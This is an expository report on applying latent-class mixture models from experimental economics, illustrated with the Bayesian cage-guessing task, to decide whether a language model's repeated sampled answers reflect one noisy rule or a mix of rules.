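# Estimating which decision rules a language model uses from its sampled answers

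## One noisy rule or several rules: the question and the data

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Experimental economists had the same problem with people, so they built statistical models to estimate which decision rules a group of subjects used, in what proportions, and with how much error. Researchers have since fitted those statistical models to language models' answers.

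In a guessing task from experimental economics, two-thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are marked with the letter N. The experimenter picks a cage with a chance device that selects A one time in three, draws six balls from it (returning each ball before the next draw), and reports four Ns. The subject then guesses which cage the balls came from. Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with the starting odds, favors B. Four Ns in six draws are about 1.4 times as likely from A as from B, but A started at odds of one to two, so its probability is about 41 percent. A subject who looks only at the sample will say A, since four in six is exactly A's proportion. Suppose a researcher asks a model this question 100 times and it answers A 70 times.

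Under the "noisy-rule reading," the model has a single rule, "pick the cage that the sample resembles," and applies it unreliably, so 30 of the answers would be slips. Under the "mixture reading," it has two rules and makes no slips, going by resemblance in about 70 calls and by Bayes' rule in the other 30. An intermediate model that goes by resemblance in 80 percent of calls and by Bayes' rule in 20 percent, and slips one time in six under either, also produces 70 As on average, so the tally alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

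A decision rule here is a function that gives a choice for every problem in a set. For example, "pick the cage that the sample resembles" is a rule because it also covers samples nobody has drawn yet, whereas "say A" is only an answer to one problem. The error rate is the probability that an answer differs from the one prescribed by the rule in use, which is 30 percent on the noisy-rule reading. Some economists instead define it as the probability of a random guess, which would be 60 percent for the same data because a guess between two options is right half the time.

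The mixture reading has a standard statistical form, the finite mixture model (also called a "latent-class model"). In this model, each subject belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, each with its own rule and error rate. The researcher estimates the share of subjects in each class by finding the values that make the observed answers most likely. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies such a model to cage experiments that the economists El-Gamal and Grether ran with students in the 1990s, and then gives the task to several versions of ChatGPT. The estimates divide 79 students in Wisconsin into classes of 32, 24 and 44 percent. The first class came closest to Bayes' rule and had the least noise. The student data form a panel, meaning that each subject answered several items. One hundred answers to one question form a panel only if they can be linked to further answers by the same subject.

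### How a sampled answer arises

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and produces them one after another. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the text. The network then computes new scores from the extended text. Temperature rescales the scores before the draw. Values below one concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, values above one spread it out, and zero always selects the most likely token.

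In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran the same models with reasoning switched off and on. With reasoning off, the whole reply was one token, the letter itself. Every call then performs essentially the same calculation up to the draw, and a 70/30 split just means that the network gave "A" a probability of 0.7. No step that occurs in some calls but not others corresponds to "using Bayes' rule this time," so the mixture reading can only be a claim about how those probabilities vary from problem to problem. With reasoning on, the model wrote a long stretch of text before the letter. An early draw can lead one call to compute posterior odds and another to compare four-in-six with two-thirds, and each text may then lead almost inevitably to its own letter, so the mixture reading describes something that could differ between calls.

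A short answer does not show that the model answered immediately. In an example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 asks for only the letter of the correct option. The reply is one letter, but the output count is 32 tokens because the model produced a block of thinking first. That block comes back empty unless the user asks for a summary. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) instead told models to give a rating from 0 to 5 and then explain it, so the explanation could not have influenced the rating. The study estimated the probability of each rating by repeated sampling, and also read it directly from the next-token distribution where the provider exposes it. Direct reading makes repeated sampling unnecessary for a single-token answer, but not for an answer at the end of a long text, because the final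 letter's probability depends on the text before it.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation between repeated answers, which is the data needed here. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) keeps each provider's default temperature partly because repeating a trial would be pointless if the output were deterministic. In practice, some variation can remain at temperature zero. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports run-to-run differences in commercial models at that setting, with GPT-4o giving the same answer in all three runs on only about a third of the two-option items. That figure needs some caution, because a smaller model that ran locally and always took the most likely token gave the same answer in every run on just 49 to 58 percent of items. This suggests that something besides random sampling differed between runs.

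A 70/30 split might also arise because the model's rule is itself to randomize. Foster's results make this unlikely as a general explanation. He told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning on and no external source of random numbers, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies in which the two probabilities differed. On this evidence, a model trying to mix 70/30 would tend to produce a split close to 100/0. Behavior varies by task, however. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) built chains of prompts from a starting value, for instance by asking for a person's life expectancy and drawing the age in the next prompt from the model's last estimate. If a model samples its answers from a spread of beliefs, the chains should end up in the same place wherever they start. All the models behaved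 that way on life expectancy, but on a coin-flip task GPT-4o-mini's answers kept depending on the starting value, which indicates a deterministic pattern.

Separate calls share no memory. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each text generation request is independent and stateless, and a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to arrange it, for example by resending the earlier messages. Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, although a beta feature can keep a conversation on the server for a few minutes. So in the cage example, the model has no record of answer 57 when it produces answer 58, and cannot adjust answer 58 to agree with it or compensate for it.

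### What counts as a subject

The question of one rule or several hardly arises with people. A student in Wisconsin answered many cage problems over two days, remembered the earlier ones, and brought the same habits to each, so the economist can give that student one rule and check it against every answer. This simplifies somewhat because people may switch strategies from trial to trial, though it is still clear which person gave each answer. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) cites a growing literature on such switching, and its own model lets a subject be "engaged" on one trial and "lapsed" on the next.

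When a researcher samples 100 answers from a language model, the same network produces all of them. The researcher can treat them as one subject answering 100 times or 100 subjects answering once, and both conventions are in use. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 independent responses to a number-guessing game and described this as similar to a laboratory experiment with 100 subjects. They then estimated what share of the responses reflected each depth of reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* also used independent calls, ten for each scenario and condition, but treated them as repeated trials of one model. The choice of convention changes the meaning of a class share, even though both studies sampled independent calls. For Kader and Lee, a class share is a proportion of calls and cannot be a proportion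 of lasting individuals. A single call also cannot form a panel, which requires repeated answers from the same subject, because it ends after one answer.

A whole conversation does give several answers that belong together, but those answers depend on each other. Foster had models make ten choices in a row, each time with a list of their previous choices in the prompt and an instruction to pick either letter with probability one half. Five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, and all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Independent coin tosses would produce that even split in about a quarter of sequences. A mixture model that treats the ten answers as independent evidence about a rule would give badly wrong results on data like these.

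*Who is More Bayesian* treated each temperature setting as a subject, like a student who completed all the trials, and each version of ChatGPT as the student's school. The authors chose this panel design deliberately, so that variation across temperatures would stand in for differences between people. They also acknowledge that the design is odd, because the researcher sets the temperature and knows its value, so it is not a hidden trait to be estimated. Two calls at the same temperature share the same amount of noise, but there is no obvious reason why they should share a rule that calls at another temperature lack.

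Many current models no longer let users choose the temperature. A user's error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5-nano accepts only a temperature of 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as removed. According to the Nette software framework's documentation, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, some other reasoning models accept a temperature but silently ignore it. A study that treated each temperature setting of such a model as a separate "subject" could report a dozen subjects that were actually identical.

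The remaining candidate is the persona, a description of a person that opens each prompt and stays fixed while the questions change. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini each of 15 questions three times, in separate calls, under each of 1,000 personas, for a total of 45,000 responses. This design comes closest to a panel of people, and the repetitions let a researcher separate variation between personas from variation between calls under the same persona.

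The classes that a mixture model finds in such data may be the ones the researcher wrote into the prompts. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, gave GPT-4.1 sixteen one-sentence personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Eight personas were written to lean toward cooperation and eight toward defection. Across four versions of the game, average first-round cooperation was between 35 and 51 percent, inside or very near the range Nakajima had set in advance from broad reference figures, but the two groups of personas differed by 51 to 72 percentage points. The estimated share of total variation that lay between personas ranged from about half to over 90 percent, depending on how the analysis treated personas that had given the same answer in all six of their games. *When Experimental Economics Meets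 Large Language Models* (2025) advises against personas unless the research requires them, since they can introduce uncontrolled variables.

The exact wording of the prompt can matter as much as any of these units. Foster's main experiment used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4, with reasoning on, always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each one in half of its 1,440 replies, and the pooled replies looked random even though they followed a deterministic rule. For the cage question, then, a researcher would want to know whether all 100 calls used the same text before interpreting the 70.

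### Why the distinction matters

The two readings predict different answers when the starting odds change. If the sample is still four Ns in six draws but the chance device selects cage A two times in three instead of one in three, the probability of A is about 74 percent, and both rules give A. A model that goes by resemblance and slips 30 percent of the time will still answer A in about 70 calls of 100, because its rule ignores the starting odds and the sample is the same as before. A model that alternates between resemblance and Bayes' rule without slips will answer A in all 100. Forecasting a model's choices outside the test set therefore requires knowing which description is right, even though both fit the original question equally well.

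The forecast from a mixture also assumes that the class shares stay the same across questions, but there is evidence that they often change, so a share of 70 percent on one question may be a poor guide to the share on a harder one. When El-Gamal and Grether's Wisconsin students went from a six-ball version of the task to a seven-ball version in which resemblance was a less convenient guide, the estimated share who used efficient rules rose from 32 to 77 percent, and *Who is More Bayesian* rejects the hypothesis that the students kept the same rules. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) builds in such changes by modeling choice as switching among a small library of deterministic rules, with weights that depend on the features of the options. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), a language model solved problems either by eliminating hypotheses or by a simpler permutation strategy. It used elimination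 more often as the number of hypotheses grew, and slightly less often when more trials were available.

The two readings also have different implications for a model's description of itself. Suppose the model in the cage example generates the statement that it follows Bayes' rule. If it has one noisy rule, resemblance, the statement is false of every call, including the 30 in which a slip produced the Bayesian answer. If it has two rules, the statement is true of 30 calls and false of 70, and it is then useful to check whether the calls that produce this statement are the same ones that use Bayes' rule. Asking the model in a new call cannot show this, because the new call has no access to the earlier ones and its self-description is one more sampled answer.

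Reasoning text from the same call is better evidence of the rule a model used, though here too the model can name one rule and then answer by another. Foster read a random sample of replies from versions of matching pennies in which one player's prize was larger. In all 16 sampled replies from Gemma 4, the model correctly computed the equilibrium probabilities for randomizing between the options, then argued for one particular option. In one reply, it noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one."

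## Estimators developed for human subjects

The estimators in this section need a panel, and the cage task supplied one. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, analyzed 4,520 answers from 257 students at four colleges in the Los Angeles area. Each student judged between 14 and 21 samples. The starting odds for cage A varied between problems (one in three, one in two or two in three), so rules that gave the same answer on one problem could give different answers on another. The students learned whether they had been right only at the end of the session, so they had little reason to change rules during it. The question from the opening example, four Ns when A started at one in three, came up 687 times, and the students answered A 263 times, or 38 percent.

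### Cutoff rules and random guesses

A sample of six balls can contain zero to six Ns, and there were three starting odds, so the task consists of 21 distinct problems. A rule assigns one of the two cages to each problem, so there are 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible rules. El-Gamal and Grether kept only cutoff rules, under which a subject answers A if the number of Ns is greater than the cutoff for the current starting odds, and B otherwise. Each of the three cutoffs can take eight values, from −1 (always A) to 6 (always B), which leaves 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 rules.

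Three of them matter for the results. In each, the cutoffs rise from odds of one in three to two in three.

- Bayes' rule is 4-3-2. It requires five Ns to choose A when A started at one in three, but only three Ns when A started at two in three.
- Representativeness, which the opening example called going by resemblance, is 3-3-3.
- Conservatism gives the starting odds more weight than Bayes' rule does. Its clearest form is 5-3-1, under which a subject needs six Ns out of six to choose A when A started at one in three.

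Hardly any student follows a cutoff rule on every problem, and a rule with no allowance for mistakes gives zero probability to the answers of anyone who departs from it once. El-Gamal and Grether therefore assumed that on each problem a subject follows the rule with probability 1 − σ and otherwise picks one of the two cages at random. They used one value of σ for all subjects and problems. A random pick contradicts the rule half the time, so the probability of an answer that contradicts the rule is σ/2. Their "error rate" is σ, but this report calls σ the "guessing probability" and σ/2 the "wrong-answer rate."

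If x of a subject's t answers agree with a rule, the probability of the whole series of answers under that rule is

(1 − σ/2)^x × (σ/2)^(t − x).

The likelihood of a rule for a subject is the product of the probabilities of that subject's answers under the rule. Multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence, meaning that once the rule is fixed, a slip on one problem doesn't change the probability of a slip on the next.

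### Sorting subjects by their best-fitting rule

Once the researcher has chosen k, the number of rules in the group, El-Gamal and Grether's algorithm tries every set of k rules from the 512. For each set, it assigns each subject to the rule in it that the subject's answers contradict least often, sets σ to twice the overall proportion of contradictions, and multiplies the subjects' likelihoods together. It keeps the set with the highest product. There are about 22 million sets of three rules. *Uncovering Behavioral Strategies* (1993), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges the use of a Cray supercomputer provided by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

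Adding rules can only improve the fit. With as many rules as subjects, each subject would simply get a personal best-fitting rule. El-Gamal and Grether offset this with a penalty that they derived from prior probabilities. They gave k rules a prior probability of 1/2^k, treated every choice of k rules from the 512 as equally likely, and treated every way of allocating the n subjects to the rules as equally likely too. There are k^n such allocations. The score to maximize is then

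log-likelihood − 3k log 8 − k log 2 − n log k,

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the likelihood, and a value closer to zero is a better fit. The table shows how this worked out for the pooled students. El-Gamal and Grether report the score, and adding the penalty back gives the log-likelihood.

| Number of rules | Students assigned | σ | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
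| 1 | Bayes 257 | 0.380 | −2198.0 | 6.9 | −2205.0 |
| 2 | Bayes 162, representativeness 95 | 0.302 | −1916.9 | 192.0 | −2108.9 |
| 3 | Bayes 120, representativeness 93, conservatism 44 | 0.277 | −1818.8 | 303.1 | −2121.9 |
| 4 | Bayes 103, representativeness 83, conservatism 43, rule 4-3-3 28 | 0.267 | −1776.0 | 384.0 | −2160.0 |

Two rules give the best score, but the decision against adding conservatism as a third was fairly close. Adding it raises the log-likelihood by 98 and the penalty by 111. Of those 111 points, 104 come from the last term, which grows because 257 people are allocated among three rules instead of two. At Occidental College, the one school where three rules scored best, one of the three was conservative.

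The estimator assigned more students to Bayes' rule than to any other rule at every school except Pasadena City College, where representativeness led 36 to 31. Students who could earn a bonus for a correct answer guessed less than those on a flat fee (σ of 0.26 against 0.35 with two rules). The 1993 version describes the error rate as "typically 20%." In the 1995 results, σ ranges from 0.22 to 0.48 depending on the group and the number of rules, so the wrong-answer rate, which is half of σ, ranges from about 11 to 24 percent. El-Gamal and Grether conclude that people are not Bayesian, but that Bayes' rule is still the most likely single description of what they do.

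Each student was assigned a rule on the basis of 14 to 21 answers, but only a few of those answers help distinguish Bayes' rule from either of the other two rules. Bayes' rule and representativeness give different answers to only two of the 21 problems: four Ns at starting odds of one in three, and three Ns at two in three. Those two problems account for 1,025 of the 4,520 answers, or about four per student. Bayes' rule and the 5-3-1 form of conservatism also differ on only two problems, which came up about twice per student. El-Gamal and Grether checked how this affects the assignments by simulating 5,000 subjects who all used Bayes' rule with σ = 0.3. When the simulated subjects had about as many problems as the real students, the algorithm assigned around 15 percent of the simulated subjects to one of the other two rules.

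### Mixture likelihood and class probabilities

A student who sided with Bayes' rule on two of the four telling problems and with representativeness on the other two fits both equally well, yet the algorithm has to put that student in one class. (El-Gamal and Grether broke ties in favor of Bayes' rule, and rarely needed to.) A finite mixture model avoids the forced choice by averaging over the possible classes. If λ_k is the share of class k and L_s(k) is the likelihood of subject s's answers under that class's rule, the subject contributes

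λ_1 L_s(1) + λ_2 L_s(2) + … + λ_K L_s(K),

and the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these sums over subjects. Economists were already using such models for games. Stahl and Wilson (1994, 1995) gave subjects a series of small matrix games, defined each type of player by the player's beliefs about the others, and estimated the share of each type from the subjects' choices. Work on guessing games builds on their likelihood.

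Once the researcher has estimates of the shares and error rates, Bayes' rule gives the posterior class probability, the probability that subject s belongs to class k:

λ_k L_s(k) / [λ_1 L_s(1) + … + λ_K L_s(K)].

For example, suppose that Bayes' rule and representativeness disagree on six items, that the wrong-answer rate is 0.1 (σ = 0.2), and that a subject gives the Bayes' rule answer on five of the six. If the subject is using Bayes' rule, the probability of those six answers is 0.9^5 × 0.1 (five correct answers and one slip). If the subject is using representativeness, it is 0.1^5 × 0.9 (five slips and one correct answer). The ratio of the first probability to the second is 9^4 = 6561. Items on which the rules agree multiply both likelihoods by the same amount, so they don't affect the ratio. With equal class shares, the probability that the subject belongs to the Bayesian class is 99.98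 percent. Even if only one subject in a hundred were Bayesian, it would be 98.5 percent.

The exponent is the difference between the number of items that favor each rule, so the evidence weakens quickly as the answers approach an even split. A split of four to two gives a ratio of 81, and an even split gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the posterior probability equal to the class share. A higher wrong-answer rate also weakens the evidence. If the rate is 0.15, roughly what El-Gamal and Grether found, a student who sides with Bayes' rule on three of four telling items produces a ratio of only about 32.

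Researchers usually fit the mixture with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess at the shares, rules and error rate and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current values to compute each subject's posterior probability of belonging to each class. The maximization step re-estimates those values as if each subject were divided among the classes in proportion to these probabilities. A class's new share is the average of its posterior probabilities across subjects, and the new error rate weights each answer that contradicts a rule by the probability that the subject was using that rule. The likelihood never falls from one cycle to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so researchers normally run it from many starting points.

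El-Gamal and Grether ran EM on their own data, keeping the rules they had already found and re-estimating only the shares and σ. With two rules, EM gave pooled shares of 66 percent for Bayes' rule and 34 percent for representativeness, compared with 63 and 37 percent from the assignments. The differences were larger with three rules. EM raised the share for Bayes' rule from 47 to 54 percent, lowered the share for conservatism from 17 to 12 percent, and raised σ from 0.277 to 0.296. Some increase in σ was expected, because assigning each subject to the best-fitting rule makes subjects look more accurate than they are. For example, a Bayesian who makes errors on three of the four problems that distinguish the two rules is assigned to representativeness and counted as making one error instead of three. The two methods' estimates converge as the number of problems per subject grows.

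### Rules the researcher does not list in advance

El-Gamal and Grether could write down every plausible rule because the cage task is so simple. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, developed a method for tasks where that is unrealistic. The working-paper version, Houser, Keane and McCabe (2002), describes a 15-round game in which 139 subjects chose between two options each round after seeing what each would pay in that round. One option paid slightly less at first but carried a large bonus for a few rounds once a subject had chosen it six times, and subjects lost points when they switched back to it from the other option. A good player gives up some points early to reach the bonus. Nobody can work out the exact optimal rule by hand, so the researchers computed it numerically.

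They used a flexible formula instead of a list of rules. In the formula, the subject compares the two current payoffs, adds an allowance for the future benefit of choosing the bonus option, and adds a random error. The allowance is a polynomial in the number of times the subject has chosen each option so far, and each class has its own coefficients and amount of error. If all the coefficients are zero, the subject considers only current payoffs. Other values can produce play that is very close to optimal. The researcher no longer has to guess the rules, but still has to guess which facts about the game subjects might consider.

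Houser and colleagues estimated the model with Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that repeatedly draws each unknown quantity in turn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. Each subject's class is one of the unknowns, so the fraction of draws in which a subject is assigned to a class estimates the posterior class probability. The researchers preferred this method to maximum likelihood because the likelihood of such a model tends to have many local peaks, and because maximum likelihood gave them no rigorous and practical test for the number of classes.

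The data favored three classes. More than a third of the subjects were "Near Rational" and lost only about 2 percent of the payoff that optimal play would have earned. About 40 percent were "Fatalist"; they played as if they did not appreciate how much their choices affected later payoffs, and lost about 12 percent. The remaining quarter were "Confused" and lost about 19 percent, although they had practiced the most. The separation was unusually clean, since 86 percent of the subjects belonged to one class with a posterior probability of at least 90 percent. Interviews after the sessions also supported the three classes. The classifications were less stable over time; the published abstract describes the agreement between practice rounds and rounds for money as "far from perfect," and attributes the differences to subjects who changed type and to classification errors.

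### Where the mistakes fall

El-Gamal and Grether's constant σ implies that a subject is as likely to slip on an obvious problem as on a close one. That seems implausible for people, and Houser and colleagues criticize it on those grounds. In their own model, as in logit choice, a mistake is more likely when the options are nearly equal in value. A logit version for the cage task is

probability of answering A = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − 2p)/s]),

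where p is the subject's probability that the balls came from A, and s is the amount of noise. At p = 0.5 the subject answers A half the time. With s at about 0.2, a subject who puts the probability of A at 41 percent will wrongly answer A in 30 percent of cases, but a subject who puts it at 10 percent will do so in only 2 percent.

This change made a large difference when *Who is More Bayesian* reanalyzed the California data for the 221 students whose records were still usable. With a single class, the cutoff model with constant errors has four parameters and reaches a log-likelihood of −1952. A logit model in which everyone has correct Bayesian beliefs and only the noise is estimated reaches −1801. The paper's preferred model also has four parameters: the noise, a bias toward one cage, and separate weights on the sample and on the starting odds. It reaches −1773. Most of the improvement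 over the cutoff model therefore comes from a more realistic account of mistakes, since the one-parameter model departs from Bayes' rule only through noise.

If the error model is wrong, the estimates can also include a class to which nobody belongs. Suppose 257 subjects all use Bayes' rule with logit errors. Each answers four close problems, with a wrong-answer rate of 30 percent, and 14 easy ones, with a rate of 2 percent. Bayes' rule and representativeness disagree only on the close problems. A researcher who assumes one class and a constant wrong-answer rate will estimate that rate at about 8 percent, which is far too low for the close problems. Under this model, subjects who slipped on three or four of the close problems are very improbable. Adding a representativeness class fits them better because it treats those wrong answers as following a different rule. The best-fitting mixture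 puts about 11 percent of subjects in the new class and, on average, raises the log-likelihood by about 51 with only one extra parameter, so any standard criterion would accept it. With separate error rates for close and easy problems, one class would be enough.

The cage task is vulnerable to this because the problems that separate Bayes' rule from representativeness are close ones. But two problems in the California data provide a check. Four Ns at starting odds of one in three give A exactly the same probability as three Ns at odds of one in two, so a Bayesian with logit errors would answer A equally often on both. The students answered A 38 percent of the time on the first problem and 14 percent on the second, where representativeness, like Bayes' rule, prescribes B. Noise around Bayes' rule cannot explain that difference, and *Who is More Bayesian* also rejects the noisy-Bayesian model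 with a formal test.

A single class that gives the starting odds too little weight is a more plausible explanation. The paper's one-class estimates put more weight on the sample (2.38) than on the odds (1.86). With these estimates, the formula gives rates of about 36 and 27 percent for the two problems. This gap is in the right direction but much smaller than the observed one, which suggests that at least some of the differences among the students are real.

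Classes can also differ in their noise while following nearly the same rule. *Who is More Bayesian* fitted a three-class mixture to the same students. Two of the classes, with 21 and 29 percent of the subjects, did not differ significantly in the weights they gave to the sample and the odds, but the noise was almost five times as high in one as in the other. The three classes therefore represent only two rules that subjects were trying to follow.

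### Choosing the number of classes

El-Gamal and Grether's penalty suits a method that assigns every subject to a class. For a mixture, the most common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts (p/2) log N from the log-likelihood, where p is the number of parameters and N is the sample size. (Many programs report this multiplied by −2, so that lower is better.) With cutoff rules, each additional class adds four parameters (three cutoffs and a share). In a panel, it is not obvious whether N should be the number of subjects or the number of answers. For the California students, an extra class would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 11 if N is 257, and by about 17 if N is 4,520. The subjects are the independent units, which favors using 257. Akaike's criterion subtracts only p, so a smaller gain in log-likelihood is enough to justify an extra class.

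Houser and colleagues compared models by their marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters instead of taking its maximum. Extra parameters spread the prior over more possibilities, most of which fit badly, so needless complexity lowers the average. They tested 12 models, combining one to four classes with polynomials of three different orders. The three-class model with the simplest polynomial had the highest marginal likelihood, and it still did when they changed the priors.

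An ordinary likelihood-ratio test is not valid for choosing the number of classes. The test doubles the gain in log-likelihood from an extra class and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which requires the true parameter values to be unique and to lie away from the edge of their range. Neither condition holds when a three-class model is fitted and there are really only two classes. The model can reproduce the two classes by giving the third a share of zero, in which case the third class's rule and error rate can be anything. It can also do so by making two of its classes identical, in which case the division between them is arbitrary. *Who is More Bayesian* nevertheless uses this test, alongside Akaike's criterion, to decide when to stop adding classes, so its test results on that point deserve some caution.

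The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test replaces the chi-squared distribution with a simulated one. To test two classes against three, the researcher:

1. fits both models to the real data and records the gain in log-likelihood;
2. generates several hundred artificial data sets from the fitted two-class model, with the same number of subjects and items;
3. fits both models to each artificial data set and records the gain again;
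4. rejects two classes if few of the artificial gains are as large as the real one.

This fixes the reference distribution but does not correct a bad error model. In the example of the 257 noisy Bayesians, the artificial data would come from a one-class model with constant errors, so they would lack the concentration of errors on close problems that produced the gain of 51. The test would strongly reject the one-class model in favor of one with a representativeness class, even though no subject belongs to that class.

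Classification entropy measures how clearly the subjects fall into classes. El-Gamal and Grether's version is zero if every posterior class probability is 0 or 1, and one if every subject is equally likely to belong to each class. Their values for the pooled data were 0.34 with two rules and 0.35 with three, which they regarded as small. With two rules, an average of 0.34 could arise if nearly all students had about a 94 percent probability of belonging to one class, or if two-thirds were classified with certainty and one-third were equally likely to belong to either class. The individual probabilities are therefore worth examining, as Houser and colleagues did. Entropy alone cannot be used to choose the number of classes, because a one-class model always scores zero.

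Predicting held-out items is a more demanding check. The researcher estimates the classes on some of the problems and tests how well they predict the same subjects' answers to the rest. An extra class that only absorbs chance patterns should not improve the predictions, and a false class of the kind described above should fail if the close problems in the new set are no longer the points of disagreement. This check requires rules that apply to the new problems. A cutoff of four Ns at odds of one in three has no meaning for a cage with different contents, but weights on the sample and on the starting odds carry over. *Who is More Bayesian* relied on this when it estimated its model on the Wisconsin students' answers to the six-ball version of the task and kept the seven-ball version for evaluation. The likelihood-ratio test favored four classes on the six-ball data, but the paper used three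 because 79 students were too few to estimate a fourth reliably.

### Two estimators on the same data

*Who is More Bayesian* also fitted its three-class logit model to the California students in both ways. Assigning each student to a best-fitting class gave a log-likelihood of −1543, while the mixture gave −1655. The paper attributes the difference of 112 to an advantage of assignment as a "pure strategy" for identifying types. But assignment can never give the lower log-likelihood, so the difference is not evidence of a better fit. For each subject, assignment uses the highest of the three class likelihoods, while the mixture uses their weighted average, which cannot exceed the highest. If a subject's answers have a likelihood of 0.02 under one class and 0.01 under another, assignment uses 0.02 and an equal mixture of the two uses 0.015. Since assignment gives at least as high a likelihood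 for every subject at any parameter values, its maximized log-likelihood must also be at least as high as the mixture's.

El-Gamal and Grether designed their penalty to remove this advantage. For 221 students allocated to three classes, it subtracts 221 × log 3, or about 243, which lowers the log-likelihood from −1543 to −1786. That is below the single-class model's −1773, so the assignment result alone does not establish that there was more than one class. The mixture provides better evidence, because its log-likelihood already averages over the possible allocations and is 118 higher than the single-class model's, with ten more parameters.

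The choice of estimator also affects how many of the students are counted as Bayesian. The class whose choices came closest to those of a perfect Bayesian contained 49 percent of the students with assignment and 29 percent with the mixture, although the two fitted models predict very similar choices for the group as a whole. A December 2025 revision of *Who is More Bayesian* describes about half of the human subjects as noisy Bayesians, and adds that nearly half of those are noisy enough to depart from the Bayesian choice frequently.

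## What the data can and cannot distinguish

Software that fits a mixture model will report class shares and an error rate even when the data contain no information about them. These estimates are meaningful only if the parameters are identifiable, which means that only one set of parameter values could produce the distribution the data come from. The parameters are not identifiable from the 100 calls in the opening example, and more calls of the same kind would not change that.

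### One question asked many times

Suppose a share λ of the calls go by resemblance, which gives A, and the rest use Bayes' rule, which gives B. In every call, the model departs from its rule with probability e. (Error rates in this section count wrong answers, not random guesses.) The probability of answering A is then

λ(1 − e) + (1 − λ)e.

If that probability is 0.7, there is one equation for two unknowns, λ and e. Any error rate e from 0 to 0.3 fits, with λ = (0.7 − e)/(1 − 2e). Under each of these solutions, every call is an independent draw with a 0.7 chance of A. Any given series of answers is therefore equally probable under all of them, and no statistic computed from the answers can distinguish them. Even a million calls would only make the estimate of the 0.7 more precise, without showing which of these values of λ and e is correct.

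Estimates from sampled answers are usually precise enough. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) sampled preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine open-weight models and found that the most probable answers stabilized quickly under repeated sampling.

Asking other questions, still one per call, helps only if the researcher makes assumptions about errors. In the first section's example, changing cage A's starting odds to two in three made both rules give A, so the mixture predicted 100 As and the noisy rule predicted 70. This assumed that the noisy rule slips equally often on both problems. If it slips on 30 percent of calls on the first problem and never on the second, it produces counts of 70 and 100, as the mixture does.

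If every problem can have its own error rate, a single rule always fits one-question-per-call data perfectly. The rule gives the majority answer to each problem, and the error rate is the fraction of answers in the minority. But a single rule with independent errors cannot produce a correlation between answers from the same subject. If subjects who give the Bayesian answer to one problem also tend to give it to another, something about them must have persisted from one answer to the next.

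### Asking the same question twice

The simplest way to look for such persistence is to repeat a question. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes an experiment in which a person faces the same choice twice within a block of about 50 trials, with many other choices in between, and then completes further blocks, perhaps on other days. His true-and-error model assumes that the person's true preference stays fixed within a block but can change between blocks, and that slips are independent. If p is the probability of truly preferring A, then

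- the probability of answering A twice is p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²;
- the probability of answering B twice is pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²;
- the probability of switching is 2e(1 − e).

The switching rate does not depend on p, because a switch requires exactly one slip whichever option the person prefers. It therefore measures the error rate separately from the mixture.

Suppose that 70 percent of subjects truly prefer A and that the error rate is 0.1. Then A makes up 66 percent of all answers (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The table compares this case with two others that have the same proportion.

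| | A twice | B twice | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 mixture, 10% errors, preference persists | 57.0% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| 70/30 mixture, 10% errors, preference redrawn at each asking | 43.6% | 11.6% | 44.9% |
| One rule that prescribes A, 34% errors | 43.6% | 11.6% | 44.9% |

When the preference persists, a researcher can calculate the error rate and then p. A switching rate of 18 percent implies an error rate of 0.1, and an overall proportion of 66 percent then implies that p is 0.7. A hundred pairs of answers are enough to tell the first case from the other two, because the expected number of switches is 18 in the first case and 45 in the others, with chance variation of about five. No number of pairs can separate the last two cases, because a mixture in which the preference is drawn again at each asking produces the same distribution of answers as one noisy rule.

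Birnbaum was replying to Cha and colleagues, who had argued that the model becomes untestable if true preferences can change between blocks. Asking a question twice gives four possible patterns of answers, and so three free proportions, but the model has only two parameters, so it can be tested. The model predicts that "A then B" will be as common as "B then A." One of Birnbaum's invented data sets has 25 switches in one direction and 5 in the other, which the model cannot explain. A language model could produce such an asymmetry if the wording differs between the two askings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that preference judgments depend on how the researcher asks for them, so both askings should use the same text unless the researcher is studying the effect of wording.

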